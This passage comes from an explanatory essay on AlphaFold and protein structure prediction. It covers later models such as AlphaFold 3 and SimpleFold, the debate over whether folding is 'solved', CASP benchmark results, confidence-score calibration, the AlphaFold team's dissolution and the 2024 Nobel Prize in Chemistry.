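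Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new architecture is 100 times more data-efficient than AlphaFold 1. That figure is probably too high. The 0.64 was measured on CAMEO, a continuous test on newly released PDB structures, and the 0.62 on CASP13 targets, which were chosen to be hard. The choice of test makes a large difference. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoseTTAFold, a system from Baker's laboratory, averages 0.80 on CAMEO targets and 0.71 on CASP14 targets. Ahdritz and colleagues also put AlphaFold 1's training set at over 100,000 chains, whereas Senior and colleagues give 29,427 domains. Chains and domains are different units, but the ratio could be closer to 30 than to 100.

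The alignment also provides some of the information about structure. Early coevolution methods inferred contacts from alignments without training on any structures, so a network with 1,000 training examples mainly has to learn to extract this information. Ahdritz and colleagues make this point, and add that nobody had yet shown the architecture to work on problems without a coevolutionary signal.

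### Later systems with less built in

AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules. It drops much of the geometry described above. Its structure module is a diffusion model, which starts with atoms at random positions and removes the noise step by step. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that the module no longer uses residue frames, side-chain torsion angles or penalties for bad bond geometry. One review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology* (2024), comments that the new module abandons almost everything people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful. A simpler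 stack called the Pairformer replaces the Evoformer, and only four blocks still process the alignment, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* (2025).

The removed parts may still have been useful in AlphaFold 2. Frames and torsion angles designed for amino acids are awkward to apply to a drug molecule, so DeepMind had reason to drop them even if they helped with proteins. AlphaFold 3 was also trained partly on structures predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, and could have learned from them some of what the old design supplied.

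Later models kept the pair table and the triangle updates. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes both kinds of triangle update, multiplication and attention, as still in use in models of the AlphaFold 3 type. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) argues that the multiplication is enough without the attention. The updates also seem to help in networks designed to do without them. The protein-design model in *Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity in Fully Atomistic De Novo Protein Design* (2025) improved on every metric with three triangle updates added, but the standard version leaves them out because they need too much memory.

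SimpleFold, from Apple, goes further. Wang and colleagues ask whether the specialised design is necessary at all, and build their system from standard transformer blocks, the attention-based units common in language and image models. It has no alignment, pair table or triangle updates, and nothing in it guarantees that rotating a protein leaves the prediction unchanged. Instead, training rotates the structures at random so that the network learns this from examples. The evolutionary information comes from ESM2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden residues in a vast number of sequences. ESMFold, an earlier system from Meta, uses the same language model but keeps the pair table and triangle updates, so it makes a useful comparison. These are the average TM-scores that Wang and colleagues report:

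| System | Evolutionary input | Triangle updates | CAMEO targets | CASP14 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, largest version | Language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold scores far below AlphaFold 2 on the harder CASP14 targets. Much of that gap may come from the lack of an alignment, since ESMFold, which also works without one, is just as far behind. Both SimpleFold and ESMFold use a language model, and ESMFold's triangle updates give it no consistent advantage. SimpleFold improves with size, scoring 0.611 on CASP14 targets with 100 million weights and 0.720 with 3 billion, although the largest version also had more training data.

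Most of those data came from other prediction systems. The largest SimpleFold model trained on about 160,000 experimental structures, 270,000 predictions from AlphaFold 2's public database, and 8.6 million more from a collection that combines that database with ESMFold's predictions. Experimental structures made up less than 2% of the total. Even in the final stage of training, which used only the higher-quality data, predictions outnumbered experimental structures. Wang and colleagues selected the predictions by their confidence scores, so SimpleFold benefited from the older systems' estimates of their own accuracy as well as from their predictions.

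AlphaFold 2 also trained on predicted structures, but these came from an initial version of AlphaFold 2 that had been trained on the PDB. SimpleFold trained on millions of structures predicted by networks with pair tables and triangle updates, so it may have learned regularities that those components helped to find. Its results show that a plain transformer can learn to predict structures well once such examples exist. Showing that AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry was unnecessary would require a plain network that matched its accuracy after training on experimental structures alone.

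## What "solved" means, and what the Nobel Prize rewarded

AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS in CASP14 was 92.4. The organisers scored models of 96 targets, which were either whole proteins or single domains. For about two thirds of these, the best model scored above 90, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues regard as competitive with experiment. Another group scored higher than DeepMind on only four targets. Even among the free-modelling targets, about 30% had a model that scored above 90, and 75% had one that scored 80 or more.

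Jumper and colleagues report a median backbone error of 0.96 Å for AlphaFold 2, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of residues in each model, so they are lower than an ordinary RMSD. AlQuraishi puts AlphaFold 2's median at about 1.6 Å with every residue counted.

He had not expected this so soon. In 2019, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, with AlphaFold 1 included, a mean GDT_TS of about 85 was conceivable in roughly five years. He thought that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. (His forecast was for a mean and 92.4 is a median, but only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70, so the median hides few failures.)

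Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the results were a solution to the classical folding problem, "at least for single proteins". Later in the article they narrowed this to single, ordered proteins, which excludes chains with no fixed shape. They also remarked that the 2018 results had already solved the classical problem for most targets, because the predicted fold was usually right. By that standard, AlphaFold 2's contribution was to make the predictions more accurate.

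The claim that the problem was solved holds only if the problem is predicting one static structure per chain, the CASP targets are a fair sample of proteins, and a score above 90 means that a model is about as good as an experimental structure. Critics have disputed all three conditions.

### One static structure per chain

AlQuraishi lists five tasks that people call protein folding: predicting the structure of a single domain, a whole chain, or a complex of several chains; predicting each major shape that a protein can adopt; and predicting the pathway by which a chain folds. He credits AlphaFold 2 with solving the task for whole chains. He estimates that it predicts their structures to within 3–4 Å more than 90% of the time, provided that related sequences exist and the chain doesn't need a partner or a helper molecule such as a metal ion.

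He still calls this a solution because he thinks it turned most remaining tasks into engineering. They may take more work than the original problem, but experts now know roughly what to do. He makes an exception for folding pathways, and possibly for proteins with several shapes. He wrote that pathways might take five years or a hundred to solve.

In February 2022, the structural biologists Moore, Hendrickson, Henderson and Brunger disputed the word "solved" in a letter to *Science*, "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". Critics of the claim generally want an explanation of how the chain folds and which forces hold it in shape, which a list of coordinates doesn't provide.

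Kryshtafovych and colleagues answer two versions of this complaint. The first is that AlphaFold 2 relies on related sequences, while a real chain folds without them. They reply that accuracy on the free-modelling targets of CASP14 did not fall as the alignments got smaller, whereas it had in 2016 and 2018. The second is that the method leaves out the folding process. In reply, they repeat the argument against Levinthal that a protein needs no special pathway to find its shape. This shows that a program can predict a structure correctly without modelling the pathway, but it does not explain how a particular protein folds.

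The network also probably did not learn the physics in the usual sense. Two of the free-modelling targets bind zinc, and another target contains two haem groups, the iron-containing molecules that make blood red. AlphaFold 2 placed the surrounding residues accurately, although its input contained neither zinc nor haem. Calculating the forces would require including the zinc, which helps to hold those residues in place. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 is trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, and PDB structures of such proteins usually include the metal.

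Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested this question in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*. They compared the order in which several prediction programs, including AlphaFold 2, assemble a structure with laboratory data on folding pathways. The programs captured some information about the pathways, but predicted them less well than a trivial classifier based on features such as chain length. So there is little reason to read AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures as stages of real folding.

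Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the networks more credit in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. They note that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can predict a small fraction of natural proteins well without any alignment, and take this as a sign that the networks learned some physicochemical rules. The two findings are compatible, since a network could learn which finished structures are plausible without learning how a chain folds into them.

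DeepMind did not solve folding as a physical process, as critics have pointed out, and Jumper and colleagues did not claim otherwise in their 2021 paper. They described their task as "the structure prediction component" of the folding problem.

### Proteins outside the contest

Because CASP is blind, DeepMind could not have tuned its system to known answers. The targets weren't unusually easy either. AlQuraishi points out that the free-modelling targets are harder than most structures in the PDB, and that the organisers found the 2020 set harder than those of the previous few rounds.

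Jumper and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 2 on 10,795 chains whose structures appeared in the PDB after the model's training cutoff. For the 3,144 chains with no close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å, again measured on the best-fitting 95% of residues. That is somewhat worse than in CASP14, but these were full chains, so a misplaced domain counted as an error.

This sample has gaps too, because Jumper and colleagues removed very short and very long chains and structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that measures proteins in solution and often captures flexible ones. Like any sample from the PDB, it also leaves out proteins whose structures nobody has managed to determine.

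Within the sample, accuracy dropped substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, although the network still predicted some proteins with very small alignments well. Having more than about 100 sequences brought only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape and can then refine it without much more help from the alignment. The CASP organisers saw no such drop among the free-modelling targets, but that set is much smaller, so the test by Jumper and colleagues is the better guide.

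AlphaFold 2 is also much weaker on chains that get their shape mainly from other chains. One of its lowest scores in CASP14 was for a protein from a bacterial flagellum, the rotating tail that some bacteria swim with. In the real structure, 52 copies interlock, and part of each copy fills a gap in its neighbour. The organisers don't count this as a failure of computation, because they had not told the participants about the assembly. That is fair to the participants, but a biologist who starts with only a sequence is in the same position. (AlphaFold 2 does better when the partners are copies of the same chain. It correctly predicted one protein made of three intertwined copies without any information about their number.)

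Sequences that don't exist in nature can cause a different kind of error. Target T1207-D1 in CASP16, the 2024 round, was a piece of a viral protein that the experimenters had cut short. Most groups, many of them using AlphaFold 2 or 3, predicted that one segment would extend as a helix. In the experimental structure, the segment folded back and joined a sheet. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut itself changed the shape, and that the programs missed this because they are insensitive to truncation. Earlier studies had found that AlphaFold 2 was also insensitive to mutations.

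The CASP14 result therefore generalizes well to natural, ordered proteins that have a few dozen known relatives and hold their shape on their own, but less well to other proteins.

### Models and experimental error

Kryshtafovych and colleagues took their threshold of 90 from earlier rounds, in which the trend line for the easiest targets levelled off at about that score. This is only indirect evidence of experimental error, so they also examined the disagreements between the best models and the experiments.

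Agreement was worse for blurrier X-ray structures and for cryo-electron microscopy structures, which suggests that some of the error lies in the experiments. But the hardest targets also tended to have the poorest data, and the organisers could not fully separate the two effects. Two NMR targets with very low scores are more informative. One protein moves between several shapes, and the prediction may match one of those shapes. For the other, the best models fitted the raw NMR measurements better than the experimenters' own structure did.

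Crystals can distort a protein too, because neighbouring molecules press on its surface. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, examined seven targets on which the best models were wrong only in small regions. Of the 105 residues in these regions, 64 were close to a contact with a neighbouring molecule. This suggests that crystal contacts explain some of the mismatches, but the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all surface residues that lie near such contacts.

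Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) reported a less favourable result in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. An X-ray experiment yields a map of electron density, and researchers build a model of the atoms to fit it. The team computed 102 such maps without using the published models, so that the maps would not favour them, and checked how well AlphaFold's predictions fitted. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Some predictions fitted very well, but others had distorted chains or misplaced domains, even where AlphaFold's confidence scores were very high.

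They also found that structures of the same protein from different crystals typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from experiment by 1.0 Å. The larger figure for predictions suggests that crystal packing does not explain all of their disagreement with experiment. A typical prediction is very close to the experimental structure, but the remaining errors can matter a great deal in drug design.

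Users need to be able to tell good predictions from bad ones. AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. During training, the network learns to predict its own lDDT-Cα, which measures the accuracy of local distances. On the 10,795 newer chains, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.76, and the fitted line was close to equality. So the score is about right on average, but it accounts for only 58% of the variation between chains (0.76 squared). A high pLDDT is also weak evidence that distant domains are in the right positions relative to each other. After CASP14, DeepMind added an estimate of the TM-score to assess this, and the estimate had a correlation of 0.85 with the true value.

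In CASP14, AlphaFold 2's error estimates scored 0.91 out of 1. Some of the least accurate estimates were for targets whose experimental structures were in doubt. Programs that rate other groups' models did much worse. The CASP community modelled ten proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, and experimenters later solved the structures of two. AlphaFold's models of those two were by far the most accurate, but only one rating program ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein.

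The confidence score is least useful for proteins that have more than one stable shape. In *AlphaFold2 fails to predict protein fold switching* (2022), Chakravarty and Porter tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that switch between two folds. They found that 94% of the predictions matched one of the known shapes but missed the other, so a prediction for such a protein can agree closely with an experiment and still be incomplete. Yet AlphaFold 2 gave moderate to high confidence to 74% of the residues that change fold.

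### Later rounds and the end of the team

By CASP16, predicting the structure of single proteins had become routine. Yuan and colleagues report that every target's fold was predicted correctly by at least one group, and they call the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) see barely any room for improvement in backbone predictions.

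Complexes are harder. According to Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, 31% of the complexes in CASP14 had at least one successful model. The figure rose to 90% in CASP15, after DeepMind had released AlphaFold-Multimer. AlQuraishi's view that complexes had become an engineering problem looked right at that point. But in CASP16 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. (This is a stricter measure, and Zhang and colleagues report a modest improvement over CASP15.)

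Antibodies bound to their targets are especially difficult to predict because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history for an alignment to reveal. The most successful group got over 60% of these complexes right. Instead of relying mainly on AlphaFold, it used a traditional docking program, which searches for surfaces that fit together. There were only eight such complexes, so Zhang and colleagues hesitate to call the result a breakthrough.

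Before CASP17, the 2026 round, the CASP organisers wrote that the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau". They chose categories in which deep learning still falls short, such as immune complexes, proteins with several shapes, and a class of difficult proteins that includes very large ones and those with few known relatives. The first results came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, lists several first places for a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin, including first for single proteins and for immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models. The report gives ranks but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show whether the plateau has ended.

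In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that DeepMind had dissolved the dedicated team. Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Others had moved to different projects at Google or to Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug discovery company, many of them more than a year earlier. Neither John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, nor Debora Marks, who helped to develop the coevolution methods that AlphaFold 1 built on, was surprised. Moult told Randolph that DeepMind had picked a problem on which it could show clearly whether it had succeeded, and "they did it".

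Moult said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. In 2026 he added that many related problems "certainly aren't fully solved yet". Randolph's examples are how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them.

### The code and the database

At the CASP14 conference, DeepMind revealed little about its method. AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk", and the organisers agreed that it fell short of what they expect. DeepMind published the full method and the code for running AlphaFold 2 in July 2021. Other groups quickly adopted AlphaFold 2, and according to Yuan and colleagues, all the winning strategies in CASP15 built on it.

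The network takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a 384-residue chain, so DeepMind could run it on entire genomes' worth of proteins. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a public database of predictions in 2021. Randolph reports that it now holds more than 200 million predictions, over 850 times the number of experimental structures in the PDB at the start of 2025. The database originally left out viral proteins. Han, Narain and colleagues describe an addition that covers 2,812 sets of viral proteins and includes about 8,000 high-confidence predictions of paired chains in *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*.

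These numbers are evidence of use, but the accuracy of each entry still depends on the protein. Experimenters have still found the models useful. Crystallographers can use a good model to recover the missing phases of their X-ray data, and this approach solved three difficult target structures in CASP14. Another model helped correct an error in an experimental structure.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry

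In October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry jointly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper "for protein structure prediction". David Baker received the other half "for computational protein design".

The citation doesn't mention folding. The Academy's press release uses the word "solve" for a 50-year-old problem, which it defines as predicting proteins' complex structures. This is the narrower of the two questions called the protein folding problem, and the one on which the evidence for AlphaFold 2 is strong. The Academy's background paper covers earlier research that the prize did not reward, including the folding simulations by Duan and Kollman and by David Shaw's group. It uses average CASP scores to show how far predictions fell short before DeepMind entered.

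A Nobel Prize can have at most three winners, so this one could not recognize everyone who contributed. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 lists 34 authors, 19 of them as equal contributors. Outside DeepMind, academic groups had worked out how to extract contacts from alignments and had begun to predict distances, and thousands of experimenters had contributed structures to the PDB. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judge that DeepMind's 2018 system built directly on ideas from the CASP community, while the 2020 system relied much more on the company's own insights. If they are right, it makes sense that the prize went to DeepMind for AlphaFold 2.

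Baker's half of the prize was for the reverse task, finding a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 his laboratory published Top7, a 93-residue protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Its crystal structure closely matched the design.
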